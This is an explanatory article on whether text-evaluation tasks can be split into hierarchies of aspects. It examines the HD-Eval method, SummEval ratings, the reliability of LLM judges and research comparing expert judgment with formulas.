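# Whether evaluation tasks can be optimally decomposed into a hierarchy of aspects

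## What does it mean to split an evaluation into a hierarchy of aspects?

Evaluating a text means scoring or ranking it by quality. Many methods replace the broad question "how good is this text?" with narrower questions about separate aspects, such as whether the facts are right and whether the sentences read well. Some divide those questions again, so that the aspects form a tree, and then combine the answers into one overall score.

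Schools and examination boards have marked work this way for decades. The practice has spread quickly since about 2023 because large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, now do much of the judging. *HD-EVAL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presented a judging method built on such a tree, and acknowledged among its limitations that "it remains elusive whether we can always optimally decompose a task hierarchically", which is still an open question.

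### One article, judged three ways

A convenient example is the summary of a news article. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected human ratings of summaries that 16 computer systems had produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three experts and five paid crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 in four respects:

- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organized account;
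- consistency: whether the article supports everything in the summary;
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and readable;
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

One of the articles reports that a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. One system mixed up the facts and wrote that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Another got the facts right but repeated a word, describing an incident "caught on camera camera camera". The experts' average scores were as follows.

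| Aspect | Summary with muddled facts | Summary with repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Consistency | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Relevance | 3.7 | 4.3 |

An *evaluation task* is the job of giving an output a score or rank that should match a stated target, usually the judgment of qualified people. Here the output is a summary, and the target might be the verdict of an experienced news editor. An *aspect* is one respect in which someone judges the output; many papers call it a "criterion" or "rubric item". If the editor reads the muddled summary and gives it a 3 without scoring any aspects separately, that is a *holistic judgment*.

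The four scores in the table form a *flat list*, meaning that all the aspects are on one level. An *aggregator* is a rule or fitted model that combines them into one overall score. The simplest aggregator is the average, which gives the muddled summary 3.28 and the stuttering one 3.58. A common refinement is to weight the aspects. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the overall score as w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the score on one aspect and each w is that aspect's weight.

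A *hierarchy* is a tree with the whole task at the root, in which each aspect may divide into narrower ones. Suppose we group consistency and relevance under "content", and coherence and fluency under "writing". (This grouping and the weights below are invented for illustration.) Averaging within the groups gives the muddled summary 2.85 for content and 3.70 for writing, and the stuttering summary 4.65 and 2.50. An editor whose staff will check the facts anyway might give writing a weight of 0.75 and content 0.25. The muddled summary then scores 3.49 and the stuttering one 3.04. These weights reverse the order of the two summaries, although no aspect score has changed.

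A flat list of aspects would produce the same reversal. When every step is a weighted average, multiplying the weights along each branch gives the equivalent flat weights, here 0.375 each for coherence and fluency and 0.125 each for consistency and relevance. The grouping changes the arithmetic only when some step follows another rule. Suppose the editor takes the *lower* of consistency and relevance as the content score, because an accurate summary of unimportant details is no use to her. The muddled summary then drops to 2.0 for content, and no fixed set of weights on the four aspects will reproduce her rule for all summaries. A tree can also affect which questions are asked and how they are worded. Liu and colleagues, for instance, include the broader aspect in the prompt whenever the model scores a narrower one.

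An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to do the scoring. A *rubric* is the written set of aspects that the judge uses, often with score levels or weights. A *decomposed judgment* is an overall score that comes from aspect scores, whether the aspects form a flat list or a tree.

### How researchers measure agreement with people

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by checking how closely its scores follow human scores on the same outputs. Three statistics are common, and all range from −1 to +1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it measures whether the two sets of scores rise together, even if the relationship isn't linear. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of outputs that the judge and humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite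 order, divided by the total number of pairs.

If people give four summaries scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge on a ten-point scale gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, then Spearman and Kendall are both 1, while Pearson is 0.89. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that the organizers of an annual machine-translation competition switched to Pearson for comparing systems in 2014, because many systems had nearly equal scores and the rank measures heavily penalized a metric for swapping two of them.

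Two papers that both report a "correlation with humans" may also have measured different things. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) distinguishes three calculations on the SummEval data: averaging each system's scores over all articles and correlating the averages, computing a correlation within each article and averaging those, and pooling every summary to compute a single correlation. Errors on individual summaries tend to cancel in the first calculation, so a judge may rank systems well but score individual summaries poorly.

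The human scores are an imperfect target. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts then reviewed their large disagreements, seeing each other's scores, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that gain may come from experts moving their scores closer to their colleagues', a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation between experts and crowd workers was close to zero. On the stuttering summary, the experts gave full marks for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave 3.2 and 2.8, apparently because they mistook some of the repetition for a factual error.

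*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, had less success with the same four aspects. It reports that in earlier experiments agreement was around 0 and annotators seemed unable to tell the four apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency. Ratings can also depend on who gives them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items, which a ranking of only a few systems can hide.

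Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that correlation with human judgments of this kind is weak support for an LLM judge, because the human judgments may not measure what they should. Of the three papers they examined that tested LLM judges on SummEval's fluency scores, only one gave the model the definition of fluency that the human raters used. The papers also used different scales, and their models scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, while the human raters had seen five side by side. These differences make a high or low correlation hard to interpret.

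Human scores can still be useful. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise Pearson correlation of 0.967. The quality of human scores as a target depends on the task and on how carefully the scores were collected. But anyone who calls a hierarchy optimal has to say whose judgment it is optimal for matching.

### Four claims in one sentence

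The sentence from *HD-EVAL* runs together four claims about evaluation tasks:

1. The task splits. Scores on separate aspects are enough to recover the overall judgment.
2. The parts form a hierarchy. Some of the aspects belong together in groups, and each group can pass a single score up the tree.
3. Some hierarchy is optimal. No other way of doing the task, holistic judgment and flat lists included, does better.
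4. This holds for every task.

Liu and colleagues consider the first two claims natural because people think this way. A reader may judge a book by its plot, characters, style and theme, and each of those by more specific aspects. They leave the other two claims open. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, though it is easy to assume that one implies the next.

**A task can split without forming a hierarchy.** Imagine an editor who forgives one flaw in a summary but never two, so that her overall score is always the second-lowest of the four aspect scores. The four scores settle her verdict completely. Now try to give content a score of its own. Compare a summary that has 2 for consistency and 4 for relevance with one that has 3 for both. If coherence and fluency are 5 in each summary, the uneven one gets 4 overall and the even one gets 3. If coherence is 1 in each and fluency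 stays at 5, the uneven one gets 2 and the even one still gets 3. The uneven summary would need the higher content score in one situation and the lower in the other, so no single content score will do. Her rule treats all four aspects alike, which means every other pair fails for the same reason, and a similar comparison rules out groups of three. She is left with a flat list, which is a tree only in the trivial sense of having one level. (The property her rule lacks is separability.)

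**A hierarchy can exist without being the best way to evaluate.** Even if another editor's verdicts follow the content-and-writing tree, somebody still has to score each aspect. A judge who cannot tell coherence from relevance will get several of those scores wrong, and may come closer to the editor's verdict by reading the summary once and giving one number. There is some evidence of this for LLM judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang that, on tasks where completeness matters a lot, judges giving one verdict did better than judges checking items separately, perhaps because omissions are hard to see one item at a time. The judges giving one verdict still had a detailed rubric, so the finding is stronger evidence against scoring aspects separately than against writing them down.

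Conversely, a tree might be the most accurate practical tool for predicting the decisions of the editor who forgives one flaw, even though it misdescribes how she makes them. Good performance by a hierarchy therefore doesn't prove that the task has that structure.

**A hierarchy can be best for one task and not for another.** Even if some hierarchy is the best way to judge news summaries, the same may not be true of legal work. Chen and colleagues describe a test called JudgmentBench, in which rubric scores recovered the quality ranking of legal answers with a Spearman correlation of only 0.150, against 0.908 for a method that compared answers two at a time. That gap is very large, but it was measured with particular rubrics, and a better rubric might close it. To refute the claim that every task is best judged by some hierarchy, one would need a task on which *every* hierarchy loses to another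 method. No collection of experiments can establish the claim, because that takes an argument covering all tasks.

"Always" here means that each task has a best hierarchy of its own, not that one hierarchy suits all tasks. The second claim is much stronger and almost certainly false. Chen and colleagues report a proof by Gupta and co-workers that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that is uncorrelated with the scores those criteria produce. The proof does not settle whether each task has its own best hierarchy.

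### Why the question matters now

Rubrics were first used to measure models and are now also used to train them, a development traced in a survey by Chen and colleagues. For HealthBench, which measures how well models handle medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. In training by reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the rubric score serves as the reward, and a procedure adjusts the model so that later answers score higher. In one small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), with about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, this raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 on prompts outside the training set. However, the researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to report, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. Larger developers seem to be doing something similar. Shan and Shao read the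 technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as evidence that rubric-like criteria are entering commercial training, though they note that the documentation is often partial. A bad split does more damage in training than in measurement. If a rubric for news summaries omits fluency, a stuttering summary scores too high, and a model trained on that score isn't rewarded for writing more fluently.

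## How did HD-Eval use the assumption, and what did its experiments show?

HD-Eval builds a tree of aspects and fits an aggregator to human scores as the tree grows. It assumes the first two of the four claims, that a task splits into parts and that the parts form a hierarchy, so its experiments cannot test either one directly. They can show whether an LLM judge comes closer to human raters when it uses such a tree than when it scores an output directly. Liu and colleagues presented the method at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. Their main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, so their scores reflect judges of that generation.

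### How the tree grows

On SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, the procedure runs like this:

1. The first layer copies the aspects that the human raters scored: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 gives every summary a score on each.
2. A language model proposes up to four narrower aspects under each of these, with a one-sentence definition for each.
3. GPT-4 scores every summary on each new aspect, one aspect per prompt, from 1 to 5. The prompt names the parent. To score sentence ordering, for example, it asks GPT-4 to evaluate the summary's coherence, and specifically to score how well the sentences follow a logical order.
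4. An aggregator learns to predict the human scores from all the GPT-4 scores so far, by making the average squared gap between prediction and human score as small as it can.
5. A statistic called permutation importance picks out the aspects in the newest layer that matter most to the aggregator.
6. The language model splits only those aspects, GPT-4 scores the new ones, and a new aggregator learns from the enlarged set. The process stops at three layers.

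Permutation importance measures how much worse the aggregator's predictions become when one aspect's scores are shuffled among the summaries. Suppose the average squared error is 0.40 (these numbers are invented). Shuffling the grammar scores raises it to 0.55, and shuffling the novelty scores raises it to 0.41. HD-Eval would then split grammar into child aspects but leave novelty whole. When two aspects overlap, the measure can understate their importance, because the aggregator can recover the information it loses from one by using the other.

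Liu and colleagues used Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that ran on GPT-4, to split the evaluation task into aspects. In their SummEval prompt, they listed all four human-rated aspects and asked for 10 to 15 narrower ones. The published tree has 25 aspects, with 4 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 9 in the third.

### Where the tree has an effect

The final aggregator takes all 25 scores at once. GPT-4's scores for coherence and sentence ordering, for example, are separate inputs, and the calculation doesn't take into account that sentence ordering is a child of coherence. The second of the four claims would require combining each group's scores into a single score and passing it up the tree, which HD-Eval doesn't do. When the aggregator is a linear regression, the result is a flat list of 25 weighted aspects. The tree affects only which aspects the language model proposes and which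 parent appears in the prompt.

For each summary, HD-Eval's aggregator predicts the human scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and each prediction can use all 25 inputs. The experiments therefore measure how well many narrow scores predict a few broader ones. The aggregator doesn't combine its four predictions into an overall score, and the original experiments didn't test a rule for doing so.

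### The main results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of text. Besides SummEval, they used Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which people rated replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the facts supplied). They also tried to predict human ratings of the naturalness of sentences that computer systems had written from structured data, using SFRES for restaurants and SFHOT for hotels. They set aside half of each dataset for testing and trained the aggregator on either all or half of the rest.

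The main baseline was GPT-4 scoring each human aspect in a single prompt, with no fitting. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores, averaged over the aspects where there are several, for the version with a small neural network as its aggregator:

| Dataset | Direct GPT-4 score | HD-Eval, fitted on 25% of the data | HD-Eval, fitted on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.538 | 0.598 | 0.617 |
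| Topical-Chat | 0.567 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| SFRES | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.470 |
| SFHOT | 0.436 | 0.494 | 0.510 |

HD-Eval improved on direct scoring on every dataset, by an average of 9% to 17% with the larger training set, but the gains were uneven. On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation rose only from 0.513 to 0.535, and nearly all of that gain came from coherence, which rose from 0.542 to 0.657. Relevance rose by 0.007, while consistency and fluency fell slightly. The aggregator is trained to minimize squared error, so it fits the distances between human scores, which affect Pearson correlation but not Spearman. This may explain part of the difference between the two statistics.

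Some of the improvement probably comes from finer scores. GPT-4 answered in whole numbers, so it often gave several summaries of one article the same score. For example, it gave seven summaries of a football story only 2s and 3s for coherence. HD-Eval's scores for the same seven ran from 2.10 to 3.89, with no ties. Overall, HD-Eval reproduced the human ranking exactly in 36.7% of cases, against 24.8% for direct scoring. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the continuous scores, but almost any method that combines several scores would produce these.

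### Taking the layers away

The most relevant evidence on hierarchy comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Liu and colleagues removed the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. In a separate run, they kept all three layers but replaced the fitted aggregator with a plain average. The Pearson correlations were as follows.

| Version | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT |
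|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, fitted aggregator | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |
| Two layers, fitted aggregator | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| One layer, fitted aggregator | 0.576 | 0.535 | 0.448 |
| No layers (direct GPT-4 score) | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| Three layers, plain average | 0.555 | 0.600 | 0.406 |

Removing layers does not always lower agreement with humans, although the paper's summary is that agreement "drops consistently on both correlation measurements". On Topical-Chat, one layer does worse than none, by 0.032 in Pearson correlation and 0.047 in Spearman. On SFHOT, the Spearman correlation is 0.364 with no layers, 0.346 with one, 0.356 with two and 0.432 with three, so only the third layer lifts it above direct scoring. The third layer makes much less difference on SummEval, where it adds 0.006 to the Pearson correlation and 0.001 to the Spearman, gains so small that they may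 be due to chance.

The one-layer version is useful because it splits the task no further than the human raters already had. GPT-4 scores the four original aspects, and the neural network adjusts each prediction using all four scores. On SummEval, this adjustment alone accounts for 0.038 of the total improvement of 0.079, or nearly half. On Topical-Chat, it makes the results worse, perhaps because the network learned accidental features of the training scores or because the prompts differed somewhat from those in the direct-scoring baseline.

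Adding the second layer raised the Pearson correlation on all three datasets, by 0.035, 0.065 and 0.022. This is the paper's best evidence that asking narrower questions helps.

### How much comes from fitting?

The plain average needs no human scores, so it gives an idea of what splitting the task achieves without fitting. Compared with direct scoring, it gains 0.017 on SummEval and 0.033 on Topical-Chat, but loses 0.030 on SFHOT. The SummEval gain is small given that it takes 25 scores per summary.

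However, the plain average may be an unfairly weak baseline. Liu and colleagues describe it as "a numeric average on all labels". If it covers the whole tree, as the phrase suggests, then the same number serves as a summary's predicted score for both coherence and fluency. On SFHOT, the average would include questions about the accuracy of figures and the coverage of the data, which have little to do with whether a sentence sounds natural. A better rule, also without fitting, would average only the aspects that descend from the one being predicted. The comparison probably understates what splitting can do by itself, but we can't know by how much without testing the better rule.

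The choice of aggregator mattered as well. The table shows the results when each type learned from half the data.

| Aggregator | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |
| Random forest | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.480 |
| Linear regression | 0.583 | 0.599 | 0.512 |
| Decision tree | 0.505 | 0.525 | 0.330 |

A decision tree here is a prediction rule made of yes-or-no thresholds, unrelated to the tree of aspects. A random forest averages many such rules. With a single decision tree as the aggregator, HD-Eval did worse than direct scoring on all three datasets, even though the aspects were the same. Linear regression kept more than half of the improvement on SummEval and Topical-Chat and all of it on SFHOT, so a weighted flat list can achieve much of HD-Eval's improvement once the aspects exist. But linear regression needed enough human scores to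 learn from. With a quarter of the Topical-Chat data, it reached only 0.495, compared with 0.567 for direct scoring.

### The controls that are missing

Liu and colleagues cite the ablation as proof that a hierarchy beats a single layer, but each step of it removes aspects along with a level of the tree. Going from three layers to one on SummEval also cuts the number of aspects from 25 to 4. The obvious control is a flat list of 25 aspects that a language model proposes in one go and GPT-4 scores without any mention of a parent aspect, with the scores fed to the same neural network. If that list also reached 0.617 on SummEval, the number of aspects rather than their arrangement would explain the result.

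A further control could also test the effect of more scores without new questions. One could ask GPT-4 for each of its four original scores six times, varying the wording or allowing some randomness in its answers, and fit the same network to the 24 numbers. The original runs used the setting that makes GPT-4's answers least random, so repeating an identical prompt would have added little. This control would probably do better than direct scoring, because random errors partly cancel across repeated scores and the combined result is finer than a whole number. How close it would come to HD-Eval is unknown.

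The ablation also doesn't test either of the places where the tree has an effect. No version leaves the parent aspect out of the prompt, and none splits aspects at random instead of by importance. Without those comparisons, the results support only the conclusion that GPT-4's scores on many aspects, combined by a rule learned from human scores, predict human ratings better than one direct score per aspect.

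### What the published trees contain

Some of the aspects overlap, which gives some reason to doubt that the trees are well organized. In the Topical-Chat tree, "topic relevance" appears in both the second and third layers. The definitions of factual accuracy and factual correctness both rule out false or misleading information. Information quantity and length are separate aspects, but both require a reply that is neither too brief nor too verbose. In the SummEval tree, the definitions of readability, smoothness, clarity and naturalness differ by a few words.

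This overlap need not hurt accuracy, because asking almost the same question four times and combining the answers can reduce random error. That is another reason to want the control with repeated scores. But the overlap does make the tree a poor description of the task, since a good breakdown of fluency would presumably not contain the same part several times.

Another problem is that SummEval's raters used consistency to mean agreement with the article. The tree includes factuality, which fits that meaning, but also "entity consistency" and "temporal consistency", which concern whether names and tenses stay the same from one sentence to the next. A summary can keep both the same and still get facts wrong. The names and order of the list suggest that the language model proposed these aspects as parts of consistency. If so, it split up the ordinary meaning of the word rather than the aspect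 that the experts had rated.

Liu and colleagues also found that HD-Eval doesn't need most of its aspects. They ranked the Topical-Chat aspects by importance, added them one at a time, and found that the most important ones were enough to reach comparable agreement. They argue that the decomposition is still valuable because it is how one finds good candidates. That is a reasonable defence of the tree as a search method, but it leaves open whether a language model would have found the same few aspects if asked for a flat list.

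Important aspects also predicted scores outside their own branches of the hierarchy. Factual correctness, factual sources and richness of content were among the strongest predictors of all four human scores on Topical-Chat, including naturalness. If naturalness were the sum of its own sub-aspects, grammar and word choice should be its strongest predictors.

Liu and colleagues report that on Topical-Chat, the neural network did well with as little as 5% of the human data. They suggest that experts share a rough consensus about what matters, which an aggregator can pick up quickly. However, with 25% of the data, HD-Eval predicted groundedness less well than direct scoring did (0.471 against 0.530).

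### Does HD-Eval match the experts?

Liu and colleagues compared HD-Eval with SummEval's three expert raters and concluded that it performs similarly to them on coherence and relevance. But they measured HD-Eval by its correlation with the average of the three experts' scores, and the experts by the average correlation across the three pairs of experts. An average contains less random error than any single rater's scores, so it is easier to correlate with.

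If the three experts' scores have the same spread and every pair correlates at r, a fourth expert of the same kind would correlate with their average at r ÷ √((1 + 2r)/3). The last column below applies this formula to the published Pearson correlations as a rough correction.

| Aspect | HD-Eval with the experts' average | One expert with another | A fourth expert with the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
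| Coherence | 0.668 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| Consistency | 0.604 | 0.913 | 0.94 |
| Fluency | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.80 |
| Relevance | 0.619 | 0.537 | 0.65 |

On this estimate, a fourth expert would do better than HD-Eval on all four aspects, though only narrowly on relevance. The estimate may overstate how well a fourth expert would do, because the experts had seen one another's scores when they reviewed their large disagreements. But HD-Eval had an advantage that a fourth expert would not have had, since it learned from those same experts' scores on the training half.

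### Weaker models and newer ones

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that were much weaker judges than GPT-4. On SummEval, HD-Eval helped all three sizes tested. For the largest, with 70 billion parameters, the average Pearson correlation over the four aspects rose from 0.29 to 0.40 with the neural network. Some of the paper's percentages make small gains look large. For example, the smallest model's correlation for fluency improved by "6100%", from 0.001 to 0.062.

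On Topical-Chat, coherence improved for both models tested, but engagingness got worse, falling from 0.594 to 0.528 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suspect that small models cannot follow finely divided questions. However, the engagingness baseline of 0.594 is the same for both Llama models and GPT-4, as is the Spearman baseline of 0.605. Three different models are unlikely to match to three decimal places on two statistics, so the baseline may be a copying error and the decline may not be real.

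*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt HD-Eval for 69 writing tasks from online retail, such as product descriptions and customer-service replies. HD-Eval has no official code, so the team reconstructed the method from the HD-Eval paper. They used a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, as the judge because the original version of GPT-4 is no longer available. The trees had three layers and about 30 aspects per task.

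Unlike the original test, this one uses an overall judgment as its target. People who work in retail compared pairs of responses and chose the better one. A method is correct when it gives the preferred response a higher score, so a tie counts as an error. Liang and colleagues compared HD-Eval with holistic scoring, with their own flat list of aspects (about 15 per task), and with LLM-Rubric, which asks the model nine multiple-choice questions and feeds the probability of each answer to a neural network.

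| Method | Three judges | Gemma-4-31B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 78.5% | 65.2% |
| Flat list, plain average | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| Flat list, fitted weights | 89.0% | 80.6% |
| HD-Eval | not run | 82.4% |
| LLM-Rubric | not run | 86.3% |

In the paper's main comparison, HD-Eval matches a plain average of the flat list, but three judges scored the flat list and only one scored HD-Eval's aspects. When Gemma is the only judge, HD-Eval scores 8 points higher than the plain average and slightly higher than the fitted flat list. Its 17-point lead over holistic scoring is harder to interpret, because a single judge that answers in whole numbers will often produce ties.

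LLM-Rubric did better still with the same model and a flat list of nine questions, so a tree of 30 aspects was not the best option available for these tasks. This doesn't prove that flat lists are superior, because LLM-Rubric also uses the answer probabilities, which carry more information than a single number. Setting up the tree also took 1,370 model calls per task, compared with one for LLM-Rubric. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the layer-by-layer ablation, so we can't tell from their results whether the second and third layers still help a newer judge.

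## Do people evaluate by breaking a judgment into aspects?

Liu and colleagues defend HD-Eval's hierarchy by analogy with people. They write that human thinking "naturally follows a hierarchical order", so an LLM judge that works through a hierarchy should agree more closely with human judgments. The analogy conflates the claim that people already evaluate by judging aspects and combining them with the claim that people evaluate better when someone makes them do so. There is good evidence for part of the second claim and much less for the first, and hardly any of the research on either concerns hierarchies.

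### What the cited works show

Liu and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* for the claim about human thinking. The article describes shortcuts people use to estimate probabilities and quantities, such as judging an event to be common because examples come to mind easily. These shortcuts replace analysis with an impression, so they are not evidence that people judge books or summaries through a tree of aspects.

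Haupt's 2018 study, which Liu and colleagues cite for "hierarchical thinking", is about designers solving design problems. People may well split design and planning tasks into parts, since someone has to carry out each part. But a reader can find a summary poor without first dividing it into parts. The remaining study, by Freitag and colleagues (2021), is about evaluation, but the translators used a tree of error types that the researchers supplied, so the study doesn't show how the translators would have judged without one.

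Research on expert judgment seems to support the analogy more directly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews evidence that a weighted sum of separate scores often predicts an expert's overall judgments well. But Dawes follows the psychologist Paul Hoffman in calling such a sum "paramorphic", because it approximates the judgments without describing how the expert reaches them.

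One experiment in Dawes's review shows that a model can fit well even when it gets the underlying rule wrong. People estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the three measurements, so the effect of each measurement depended on the other two. A plain sum of the measurements ignores that dependence, but it still correlated with the true value at 0.97.

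### Experts against formulas

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts with formulas. In a typical study, both use the same scores for each student or patient, but the experts form an overall judgment while the formula adds up the scores with fixed weights. Four of the comparisons that Dawes reports had real outcomes to predict, and the table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each.

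| Outcome and judges | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

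The "model of the judge" is a formula that researchers fitted to a judge's own predictions and then used in the judge's place. It beat the judges it imitated, apparently because it applied their policy the same way every time. The random weights kept only the direction of each score, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor, and they beat the judges too. Equal weights did better still. In the three student comparisons they even beat weights fitted to past outcomes, which pick up accidents of the sample. (The committee's 0.19 rests on only 23 students, so that gap is uncertain.)

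Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. One of his examples is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the survival times, but the doctors had evidently coded useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

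Most of this early evidence came from clinics and universities. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. They never allowed the formula to use information that the experts lacked, and in many of the studies the experts knew more. These are the average correlations with later performance:

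| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strict estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Training performance | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strict estimate allows for the loss of accuracy when weights fitted on one group are applied to a new one. Under that estimate, the formula loses its advantage for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, but the experts don't outperform it on any of the five outcomes. Its advantage for job performance is large under either estimate.

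*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a wider review of studies on health and behavior by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found a smaller advantage. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Dawes rejects the objection that researchers got such results by choosing poor experts. He says that only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat equal weights, and that critics had had 25 years to produce better judges. He knew of one published exception to the rule that a model of the judge beats the judge. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios to remove their skew, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

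### Why a formula need not be a tree

These studies compare ways of combining information, which is the last step of an evaluation. Their results favor a fixed rule over intuition, and the winning rule is typically a flat weighted sum. They don't test whether grouping the scores helps, and Dawes's results suggest that grouping often makes little difference.

When aspects are not negatively correlated, different weighted sums of them tend to produce similar rankings. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Regrouping the aspects in a tree of weighted averages only changes how much weight each aspect has in the overall score, so the overall ranking often changes little. Individual pairs can still swap places, as the two news summaries did.

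Grouping can matter more when aspects overlap. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each aspect. The three aspects were stopping an attacker from returning fire, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. But the ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so harm received about two-thirds of the total weight. A tree with "effectiveness" and "harm" weighted equally at the top would have given harm half. Which weighting is better depends on what the city wanted, which the ballistics ratings did not measure.

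Fitting the weights avoids choosing them by hand, but it requires data. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. For HD-Eval's 25 SummEval aspects, that would be 375 to 500 rated summaries. SummEval has 1,600, so half of them (800) would be plenty, but a quarter (400) would be barely enough.

Most of these studies compare predictions with a later outcome, such as grades or job performance, whereas an LLM judge usually has to match people's verdicts. If those verdicts are inconsistent, a formula gains less from being more consistent than people. Dawes's faculty ratings are closest to the LLM case because the target was itself an opinion, the average rating from between five and six professors per student.

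Kuncel and colleagues think inconsistency is also the most likely reason the experts were less accurate. An expert may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. Research they cite finds that these departures from a fixed policy add little or no insight on average. Of the remedies they list, they expect averaging several raters' judgments to help most, and this doesn't require splitting a judgment into aspects.

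### Scoring first and judging last

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review) recommends splitting a decision into aspects but ending with a holistic judgment. The method grew out of interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall intuitive rating, which predicted success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

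In the business version, a board considering an acquisition similarly lists the key issues in advance, rates each one on its own evidence, and delays general discussion until all the ratings are displayed. The board then discusses the deal as a whole and votes. Rating the issues separately is meant to limit halo, the tendency for one good impression to raise every other score.

The article advises against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because weights leave no room for interactions among the criteria. That advice fits poorly with the research on formulas, which suggests that accuracy is lost in the last intuitive step. Based on the army result, one could reconcile the two by keeping the average and using the late intuitive judgment as one more input.

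In the article's only example with two levels, a venture capital firm judges a company's founders on problem-solving, technical expertise, resilience and open-mindedness, and the founders are one of several factors in its decision. Members of the firm said the method saved time and had improved several decisions, but the article says quantitative effects will take years to assess. So the evidence for separate scoring comes mainly from hiring, where dozens of studies favor structured interviews, which need only a flat list of traits.

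### What a list of criteria can miss

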